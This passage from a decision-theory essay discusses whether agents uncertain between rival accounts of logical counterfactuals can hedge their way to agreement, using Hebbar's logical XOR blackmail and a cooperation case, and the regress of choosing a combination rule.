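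MacAskill and colleagues extend their argument to agents who are unsure between CDT and FDT. An agent could weigh rival accounts of logical counterfactuals in the same way, and this would sometimes produce real agreement. In Hebbar's logical XOR blackmail, burning the $10 gains the agent $999,990 under the forget-only version and loses it $10 under the cut-and-forget version. An agent that hedges will therefore burn the money if it gives the forget-only version a weight above 0.001%, so two agents with weights of 1% and 99% would both burn it.

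With the stranger, the stakes are too similar for this to work. Cooperating is better by 0.6 on the forget-only version and worse by 1 on the cut-and-forget version, so an agent cooperates only if it gives the forget-only version a weight above 62.5%. Agents with weights of 20% and 80% would still act differently.

Hedging also requires a rule for combining the decision theories an agent is unsure about, and she could be unsure about that rule too. One alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely, without hedging. To choose between that rule and hedging, she would need a further rule, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has some solution.

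If there is a correct account of logical counterfactuals, agents can treat their weights as guesses about which account it is, and better arguments could bring those guesses together. If there is no correct account, the weights must mean something else. They could represent how much authority each account has, as Nozick proposed for CDT and EDT, which he suggested both have some. But agents would then need to agree on how much authority each account has. If there is no fact about that either, one agent could give an account a weight of 20% and another could give it 80% without either making a mistake.
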